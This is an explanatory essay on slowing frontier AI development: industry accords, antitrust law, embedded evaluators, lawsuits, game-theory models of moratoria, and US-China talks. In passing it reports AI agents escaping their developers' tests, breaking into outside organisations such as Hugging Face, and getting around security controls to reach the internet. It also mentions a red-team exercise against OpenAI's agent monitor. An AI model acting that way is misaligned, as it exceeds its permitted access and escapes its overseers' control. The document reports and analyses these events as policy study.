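AI companies increasingly keep the technical details of their models secret. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing both competition and safety. A norm of secrecy is easy for companies to follow when it also protects their profits, so their compliance doesn't show whether they would follow a norm that cost them money.

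### Does self-regulation prevent laws or prepare them?

Critics argue that companies regulate themselves mainly to persuade governments not to. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that industries sometimes do this, and compare two well-known American schemes. The chemical industry created Responsible Care in the 1980s, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. For years the scheme had no outside inspections and no real penalties, so companies with bad practices could join to improve their reputation without changing those practices. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimated that factories owned by its members polluted about 16 percent more than similar factories owned by non-members.

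Nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. It inspects plants and spreads good practice, and experts generally consider it more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be due to its agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor the scheme and impose real sanctions. The operators also knew that one more accident anywhere could close all their plants. An accident at one AI developer could likewise damage the reputation of the others, but no regulator backs the White House accord, so it looks more like Responsible Care in its early years.

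The accord's timing supports the critics. Congress was deadlocked, and Trump opposed federal AI legislation and said that companies should police themselves. Alex Pascal, who heads Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, responded that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the harm. But two signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI, were asking for binding laws in the same month, so signing the accord doesn't show that they wanted to avoid regulation, even if it makes it easier for politicians to delay.

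Defenders reply that voluntary schemes produce standards that lawmakers can later adopt. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start", and the text says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. This has happened before. Three months after the 2023 pledges, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, though Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53 then required large developers to publish safety frameworks much like those the companies had promised in Seoul.

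A law based on an industry standard may have the same gaps as the standard. In Seoul, each company made a voluntary promise to set its own limits on risk. SB 53 legally requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but it still lets them choose how much risk to accept.

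## Agreements between rival companies to slow down, and competition law

Rival developers could go further than the White House accord and agree among themselves to slow down. But competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back products, because companies usually do so to raise prices.

### What a slowdown has in common with a cartel

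A cartel is a group of rivals that agree to limit competition, for example by selling less so that prices rise. Each member would earn more by secretly selling extra, so the group must be able to catch and punish cheats. AI developers that agreed to slow down would have the same problem. The table compares such developers with the oil exporters' group OPEC, whose members are states and largely beyond the reach of competition law.

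| What the agreement needs | Oil exporters | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| A shared measure | Barrels a day | Computing power used in training, test scores, or time between models |
| Verification | Outside estimates of each country's production | Embedded evaluators or data centre records |
| A response to breaches | Saudi Arabia has sometimes raised its own output, which cut everyone's prices | The others speed up again, or a government imposes a penalty |
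| Enough participants | Producers outside the group can replace the missing oil | Developers outside the group can overtake its members |

When developers agree to slow down and one of them cheats, the others can punish it by racing again, but this brings back the danger they had agreed to avoid. A price war after an oil cartel breaks down at least gives customers cheaper oil.

A slowdown also differs from a cartel in its purpose and in who is meant to gain. Suppose waiting three months for a better model costs customers 30. An accident would cost the public 1,000, and developers use the delay to cut its probability from 5 to 1 percent. This saves the public 40 on average, which is more than customers lose, so the delay is worthwhile. If the developers do no safety work during the delay, customers still lose 30 and the public gains nothing.

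Companies might profit from an agreed slowdown whatever their motive for supporting it. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to train and earns $500 million a month until a better one replaces it. If that happens after six months, the model only covers its cost. If all the developers agree to wait nine months before releasing a better model, it makes a profit of $1.5 billion. Outsiders therefore can't infer a company's motive from its support for a slowdown, and would have to look at what it does with the extra time.

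### From the employees' letter to the September essay

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask for a pause, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes the request as one for the ability to brake if necessary. They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

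Some signatories were senior enough to influence their companies' schedules, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories did not agree on a remedy. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design the arrangements voluntarily before the government stepped in, the approach competition law makes hardest.

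That summer AI agents repeatedly escaped from their developers' tests and attacked outside organisations. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed three steps. The law firm Holland & Knight summarises them in an analysis of the legal risks:

1. Each company admits embedded evaluators.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on development. A model that could break into software at a certain success rate, for instance, might have to pass specified safety tests before its developer could improve or release it. Companies could also limit training computation, the design of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI.
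3. Democracies reach a verifiable agreement with other countries, including China.

A company can take the first step alone, and Anthropic committed to doing so. The second step requires an agreement between rivals. Even with one, Amodei thought American companies could not safely slow down by more than their lead over Chinese ones.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) wrote "Dario is right" after about an hour. Sam Altman of OpenAI then agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". In the evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. None of their public replies included a speed limit, a date or a way to tell whether anyone had slowed down.

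David Sacks, who had been Trump's adviser on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that they really wanted regulatory capture. But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would fail this test even if it sincerely wanted a rule that bound everyone.

### Who can see how fast a company is going

In a 12 September post, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), Altman also promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic's first embedded team came from the non-profit METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) explained that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it would let evaluators see the withheld information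 and publish their conclusions.

Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can remove some information, such as customer data and model design details. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes three tiers of access, with only METR in the top one. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, carry out narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

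METR's first report from this arrangement appeared on 5 November and included the kind of measurement an agreement on the pace of development would need. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI assistance explained much of the increase, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports.

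However, rivals can't check that estimate themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Publishing all the evidence might have sped up the race, but without it rivals have to trust METR's judgement. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so two honest evaluators could disagree about whether a company had broken a speed limit.

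The team's small size is another limit. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", in comments collected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared itself with large banks, which have whole teams of resident examiners. Krell's company sells security services, but his argument is reasonable, because six people can't read everything that thousands of employees write, and they also have to run their own tests.

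In a shorter examination, OpenAI let an employee of METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spend three weeks attacking the system the company uses to monitor its own agents. They found several new weaknesses. A project like that can improve a safeguard, but outsiders learn little from it about how fast the company is developing new models.

### What the companies did that autumn

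Lotz reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI was responding to its own incident, so it would probably have delayed the training even without Amodei's essay.

Anthropic announced its own measures on 30 November, in a second essay that also set out Amodei's principles for legislation. It had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its safety work by January. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, Anthropic had used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.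 It had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it won't use the model for research that would make later models more capable, though safety work is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If each model took 30 days to build, a 14-day wait would allow about eight generations a year, compared with three under a 90-day wait. Anthropic may lengthen its wait later, but if it alone waited 90 days, its rivals could use the time to get ahead.

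Companies kept releasing new models despite the endorsements. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, a partisan site. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. These releases don't show how fast research was going, since developers start work on a model months before they release it.

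Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that outsiders could ever confirm Anthropic's delay. Nobody outside the company had seen the original November date, and Anthropic decides for itself when its safety work is finished and which research counts as safety work. An embedded evaluator could check some of this. Securities law provides another check. In October, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement could expose it to lawsuits. For this reason, even *Same Song, New Ticker* accepts that Anthropic had delayed something.

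The prospectus also warned investors that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors. Anthropic's shares still rose 15.9 percent on the day of the second essay, but they were joining a major stock index that day, and funds that follow the index had to buy them. The rise therefore doesn't show that investors thought the delay would cost Anthropic nothing.

### What American law allows

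Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would ban almost every contract, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. Some agreements between rivals, including price fixing and plain limits on output, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without asking whether they did any good. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

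Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output. If it did, the companies probably couldn't defend the agreement by showing that it made AI safer. Their legal position would be much stronger if they funded safety research together and each chose its own timetable.

The US Supreme Court has rejected safety as a justification for an agreement to limit competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI developers could try to argue that their case is different because a safer model is a better product, so their agreement benefits customers. That argument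 is weaker when the model endangers people who never bought it.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some protection by requiring courts to judge joint research projects by the rule of reason. It also lets companies that notify the government of a project limit any damages to the plaintiff's actual loss, instead of the three times that loss normally available in competition cases. But the act's definition of a joint project generally excludes agreements that restrict what members research elsewhere. Developers could therefore use the act to share the cost of studying deception by AI models, but not to agree not to train larger models.

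| What the companies do | How American competition law would probably treat it |
|---|---|
| One slows down on its own | Section 1 doesn't apply, because there is no agreement |
| Several ask Congress for a speed limit | Lawful, even if the limit would reduce competition |
| Several run a safety research project | Rule of reason, with lower damages if they notify the government |
| Several adopt the same safety test | Usually rule of reason, but riskier if the test delays products or shuts out rivals |
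| Several agree when to train or release models | The riskiest case, which a court might condemn without weighing the benefits |

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between companies or issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. The two statements are compatible because OpenAI can admit evaluators without any agreement, but it can't safely agree on a training schedule with Anthropic.

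A waiver from the Justice Department wouldn't fully protect the companies from lawsuits. The department can announce that it doesn't intend to sue, but customers and state governments could still sue. To block those suits too, Congress would have to pass an exemption or the president would have to use an existing one.

European law bans agreements that restrict competition, but can allow one if it brings benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts no more than necessary and leaves some competition. Two cases suggest how the European Commission might approach a slowdown. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology. In 1999 it allowed washing machine makers to agree to stop selling their least efficient models, partly because this would benefit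 the environment. AI developers would argue that they, like the washing machine makers, were holding back a harmful product, and they would need evidence that the delayed models were dangerous.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. The plaintiffs claim that the companies agreed to make slower progress than competition would have produced, and that this makes a subscription worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say the coordination began with the employees' letter in July and that most of it took place on 12 September.

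The subscribers object to replacing each company's own responsibility with collective restraint, which they call a "shortcut". They don't object if a company slows down by itself, or if companies ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer also argues that AI could escape human control if private agreements between profit-seeking companies determine its safety, so both sides claim to be protecting the public from dangerous AI.

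The plaintiffs have to show that the companies made an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required such complaints to include facts that suggest one, because rivals often act alike for their own separate reasons. Four executives who publicly praise the same essay may just share an opinion. But companies can face legal action over public statements. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against the coupon publisher Valassis, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to invite its main rival to end a price war.

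To collect damages, the subscribers must also show that they lost something. Google's releases that autumn make this harder, and nobody knows what models the companies would have offered without the alleged agreement. If the subscribers could show that 20 million people had each lost $10, the companies would owe $600 million, because the damages would be tripled.

The case had not reached these questions by mid-November. SpaceXAI relied on an arbitration clause and tried to separate its case from the other defendants'. The plaintiffs opposed this in October (Koenig, 2026), and the judge refused to separate the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). That ruling concerns who stays in the lawsuit, not whether the companies agreed to anything.

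Other plaintiffs want the opposite result. On 12 November a group of non-profits sued the same four companies and Meta, asking a California court to stop them from developing more advanced models. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the non-profits rely on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. If they won, all five companies would have to stop at the same time, without needing one another's agreement. Florida has asked a court to stop OpenAI alone from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI replied that such policies should apply to the whole industry, as one would expect from a company that fears losing ground to its rivals.

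### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Smaller developers worry that a slowdown would preserve the leaders' advantage. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, a developer backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimates that its model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He told NPR that if everyone froze development, whoever had the strongest model that day would dominate the market. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, expects that locked-out rivals would have to sell themselves to a leader or close. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* reports both views.

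How far this is true depends on whom the slowdown binds. Take a follower six months behind a leader, and measure progress in months at the old speed:

| Who slows down | Leader's progress in a year | Follower's progress in a year | Gap after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Both, to half speed | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Both stop | None | None | 6 months |
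| Only the leader, to half speed | 6 months | 12 months | None |

Only the case in the last row helps the follower. In the first three rows, the gap in capability stays the same, but the follower takes longer to reach the leader's present level. At half speed this takes a year, and during a freeze it never happens. Meanwhile, the leader can sign up customers who would otherwise have had a better alternative.

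A limit that applied only to the most capable models would work like the last row. A follower could go at full speed until it reached the limit. AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing in roughly this way, as controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level of capability. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected specifically to a "blanket, privately coordinated slowdown". A public rule with a capability threshold would be neither blanket nor privately coordinated, though a company that hoped to become a leader might still dislike it.

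However, as followers catch up under such a limit, more companies reach the frontier and the gaps between them shrink. In several of the race models, this makes an accident more likely unless the rule then binds the newcomers too. A slowdown that keeps the leaders ahead may therefore be safer but worse for competition.

### Slowing down without a private deal

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a "ruse", but still propose a way to structure safety talks between developers until Washington provides better leadership.

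The government could also take part in the talks. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, companies that join a government-approved voluntary agreement have a defence against competition lawsuits. Officials must attend the meetings, and the attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would serve the purpose. In 2020 the government used this law to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Officials can stop companies from discussing prices or dividing up customers, but they may still favour the large companies they deal with most. Smaller developers would be better protected if they could attend too.

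To use section 708 for AI, the president would have to find a direct threat to national defence or to the programmes that prepare for it. Such a finding is unlikely for now, because Trump responded to the September proposals by calling the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*).

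Companies might slow down without any agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can hold back because each watches the other and would speed up if its rival did. American law generally allows a company to respond to what its rivals do, as long as they haven't agreed on it. Published evaluations would make this kind of restraint easier, because each developer could see whether the others had slowed down. An evaluator who privately passed one company's plans to another would create a legal risk, since a court might take that as evidence of a secret agreement. Developers would also need comparable figures for every major rival, but METR's estimate in November covered only Anthropic.

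## Cooperation between states

A slowdown that binds American developers doesn't bind Chinese ones, whether Congress imposes it or the companies agree on it. The two states then face the same problem their companies faced. Suppose a strict safety law costs the country that passes it 50. Because an accident in either country would hurt both, the law reduces the expected damage to each by 40. A country that passes the law alone loses 10, while its rival gains 40 at no cost. If both pass it, each gains 30.

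A government can solve this problem for companies by fining those that cheat. States have no government above them, so a treaty lasts only while its members prefer staying in it to leaving. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

### Racing for advantage and racing out of fear

The example is a prisoner's dilemma, but states can also end up in an arms race that none of them wanted. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, describes how the steps a state takes to protect itself often make other states less safe. Those states arm in response, which seems to confirm the first state's fears. In its purest form, this security dilemma is an assurance game, because each state would hold back if it could be sure the others would too.

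| | Prisoner's dilemma | Security dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Why a state races | It gains by racing even if its rival holds back | It fears that its rival won't hold back |
| What would stop it | A penalty for racing, or a larger reward for restraint | Good evidence that its rival is holding back |
| What the wrong policy does | Reassurance gives the rival a chance to cheat | Threats make the rival more afraid |

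Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst when attacking was easier than defending and when nobody could tell preparations for the two apart. With AI, they are hard to tell apart, because a model that finds flaws in a country's own software so that engineers can fix them can also find flaws in another country's software.

A state that wants to stay ahead of its rivals will find it hard to reassure them. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) quotes Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, giving that assurance on 1 December, but he also said that Washington did "insist on a favorable balance of power" in the region. Chinese officials could find the first statement reassuring and still want to arm because of the second.

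### A model of a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) works out when two states would each gain by pausing the development of superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly all economically relevant work. In its model, each state chooses once between pausing and racing.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Δ | The capability gap. It is 0 if the states are level |
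| W | The winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W |
| C | The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence to each state, on the same scale. It can be larger than 1 |
| σ | Technical uncertainty. The larger it is, the less a lead or extra speed affects who wins |
| s | The winner's chance of avoiding a catastrophe: 1 if it paused, 0.85 if it raced |

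If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while its rival pauses gains speed equivalent to a 0.15 increase in capability. If either state causes a catastrophe, both lose C.

Suppose the states are level, W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 4. If both race, each wins half the time. Winning is then worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.25 on average, and losing is worth −0.15 × 4 = −0.6, so each state expects about −0.18. If only one races, it wins 82 percent of the time and expects 0.82 × 0.25 = 0.20. The state that paused expects 0.18 × 1 − 0.82 × 0.6 = −0.31. The full payoffs are:

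| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.31, 0.20 |
| **A races** | 0.20, −0.31 | −0.18, −0.18 |

This is an assurance game. Each state does better by pausing if it thinks the other is more than about 31 percent likely to pause. The danger affects their decisions because they can remove it by both pausing, whereas in Tan's "suicide region" it made no difference because the rival would deploy anyway.

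The paper's formulas give two cutoffs for evenly matched states. Below the lower cutoff, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma and both race, while above the upper cutoff, each pauses even if the other races.

| Winner's advantage W | Uncertainty σ | Both race if C is below | Each pauses whatever the other does if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

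A moratorium is therefore easier when the loser still shares some of the benefits, or when nobody is sure that a sprint would succeed.

A gap between the states can help or hurt a moratorium. Suppose one state leads by 0.2, with W and σ as in the first row. If the leader pauses, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent by racing. At C = 3 this gain is worth the danger, so the laggard races while the leader pauses, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". At C = 4 the laggard does better by pausing too. The leader pauses at both values of C, whatever the laggard does, so at C = 4 the moratorium holds even if the states don't trust each other.

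The word "pause" is misleading here, because when both states pause in this model, one of them still wins the race safely. A permanent ban would have no winner, so its appeal would depend on how much each state valued a world without superintelligence. At C = 4, a state that was certain to win if it broke the ban would expect a payoff of 0.25, so it would keep the ban only if it valued the existing situation at more than 0.25.

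The 15 percent risk from racing is also an assumption, based loosely on surveys of researchers. If the risk were 5 percent and racing gave correspondingly less speed, the lower cutoff in the first row would rise from 1.6 to 2.9. The model leaves out domestic politics and the possibility that the loser still builds its own system.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. They point to open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at a British summit in 2023 and the safety institutes founded since. Most of this evidence shows that researchers and voters are worried, but whether states cooperate depends on what their leaders believe, and Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2025 statement calling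 for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe and the public supports it.

### Treaties that make staying out expensive

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, shows how a treaty can work without a world government. It took effect only after at least 11 states, accounting for two thirds of world consumption of these chemicals, had ratified it. Members then had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members. Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these two rules worked together. The entry rule protected early members from bearing the cost alone, and the trade penalty for staying out grew with every country that joined.

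Suppose a country saves 20 units by staying outside a treaty but loses 3 units in trade for each member that shuts it out. Joining is worthwhile once there are seven members, because staying out would then lose it 21. If the treaty took effect with five members, it might stay at five, but if it took effect only with seven, it could attract everyone else. An AI treaty could take effect only once both the United States and China had ratified it.

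The main objection is that the ozone case was unusually easy. Chemical companies could develop substitutes, but a state that gives up advanced AI has no equivalent substitute. Trade penalties large enough to move the United States or China would also hurt the countries that imposed them. Supporters can reply that the penalty could be limited to chips. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines needed to print the most advanced chips efficiently, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Restricting chips would put pressure on most countries, but less on the United States, whose companies design them, and the pressure on China would weaken as the Chinese chip industry improves.

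### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. With fewer chips, Chinese developers should fall further behind, which would give American developers more time for safety work. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that a November 2026 rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from renting such chips in other countries' data centres. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

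Critics object that export controls make the security dilemma worse and push China to build an industry that nobody else can restrict. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says he has seen few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best AI chip that China can buy with a licence. He attributes this to China's efforts to develop its own chips, though he thinks it is "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If he is right, the controls are delaying China now but may stop working later.

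Time helps safety only if the leader uses it for safety. The export rules don't require American developers to do that, and Bessent wants them to keep their lead as a defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. In the moratorium model, if controls turn two evenly matched states into a leader and a laggard with a gap of 0.2, a mutual pause becomes certain at C = 4, but at C = 3 the controls prevent a pause that the states could have reached through trust.

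### Checking the computers

States that agreed to limit training would need to check on each other, and chips are easier to count than ideas. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a system with three parts:

1. Each advanced chip occasionally stores a record of the model weights it is working on.
2. The developer keeps enough information about each training run to show inspectors what it did. The inspectors take a sample of chips and check that the stored records match.
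3. Inspectors track chips from the factory, so that nobody can secretly collect a large number.

Sampling can work well on chips that inspectors know about. If a state misuses 1 percent of its chips and a check always reveals misuse, inspectors who check 300 chips at random will catch the state about 95 percent of the time. But however many of these chips they check, they won't find others in a data centre that the state never declared. Nuclear inspectors had this problem in Iraq, which ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while they visited its declared sites.

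Supporters reply that a hidden data centre large enough to train a frontier model would need a lot of electricity and cooling, which satellites and spies might notice. The chip factories are also few enough to watch. Such monitoring works less well as developers learn to train capable models with less computing power, and it can't account for chips sold before tracking began. States may also refuse inspections that could reveal military or commercial secrets. Shavit's system limits this risk because inspectors could check a training run without taking the model away, but both sides would have to trust the hardware that produced the records.

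### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states could restrain each other without a treaty, because rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to dominate the others through superintelligence. The rivals could begin with spying and covert interference with training, then escalate to cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, and finally to physical attacks. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and says the great powers are already in this position.

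Suppose a state would gain 100 if its AI project succeeded and lose 50 if rivals sabotaged it. The state should not start the project if the chance of sabotage is above two thirds. Sabotage requires rivals to detect the project in time, be able to stop it and be willing to risk retaliation. It may also cause only a delay. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them.

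The most serious objection is that the red line is unclear. A state can recognise a nuclear strike, but it would have to guess which training run could lead to superintelligence, and a wrong guess could start a war between nuclear powers. AI accidents add to this danger, because a state that expected sabotage might mistake one for an attack. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face without anyone ordering them to.

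Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that rivals will consider sabotage anyway, so it is safer to settle the rules beforehand. They recommend that states put data centres far from cities and make clear how they would escalate. Verification would also help, because a state that can see a project is harmless has no reason to attack it.

### A joint laboratory

A more ambitious proposal is to replace the rivals' projects with a shared one. The usual model is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that 12 European states founded in 1954. In *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed that a single international laboratory should be the only institution allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and that its members should share the benefits. States would then have no exclusive benefits to race for, and their scientists could see what the laboratory was doing.

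CERN is a poor guide to how states would behave in a joint AI laboratory, because its discoveries have little direct military value. Members would argue about where to put the laboratory and who controlled the models. It would also concentrate a great deal of power and be an obvious target for thieves. A member could take the knowledge home and start a secret project, so even a laboratory with the exclusive right to develop this kind of AI would need verification that states weren't developing it elsewhere.

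States could start with a joint laboratory that does only safety research. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho and colleagues, 2023) describes such a project and two difficulties with it. The laboratory would need access to models that companies want to protect, and it might draw safety researchers away from those companies. It would supply a public good that states tend to underfund, without requiring either side to give up its lead. But it wouldn't stop the race, and some of its results could speed up capability research.

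### Contacts between Washington and Beijing

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI but had not announced any limit on its development. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) dates the new round of safety talks to a May summit in Beijing. Former American officials thought the talks would give Washington useful information about China's progress and weaknesses.

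In September Trump and Xi Jinping set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. They could not fully agree on what to call the technology. In the official texts reprinted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese government an "AI Dialogue". Both governments expected another exchange in November, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) interpreted as the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that month. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

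At that meeting, on 19 November, Xi called for more coordination on AI safety, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

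The incident channel could do more for the security dilemma, if it works. Suppose an American company's AI agent accidentally shuts down a Chinese hospital. A quick explanation could stop China from treating the accident as an attack, though China would need a reason to believe it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on, and probably assign technical staff. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want the two governments to start talking regularly before they need to.

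The channel doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI, and Trump has shown no sign of wanting such a limit. Before the September summit he said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*, and he had asked American companies not to slow down. In Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation". According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the presidents are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

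### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

The case against slowing AI development is strongest when only the United States slows down. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned in 2025 that a one-sided moratorium would give China "an enormous advantage", and cited the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in pursuit of superintelligence. If winning the AI race brings lasting military power, even a small risk of losing it could outweigh the benefit of a few extra months of testing.

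How long the United States could wait without falling behind China depends on its lead. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had lagged the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. If the gap were still seven months and the United States slowed to half speed while China did not, the lead would last 14 months. The estimate predates most of this year's models and covers only models that outsiders can test, so an unreleased model in either country could change it. China is further behind in making chips, but that doesn't translate directly into a lag in models, because its developers can also use imported or rented chips and train more efficiently. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

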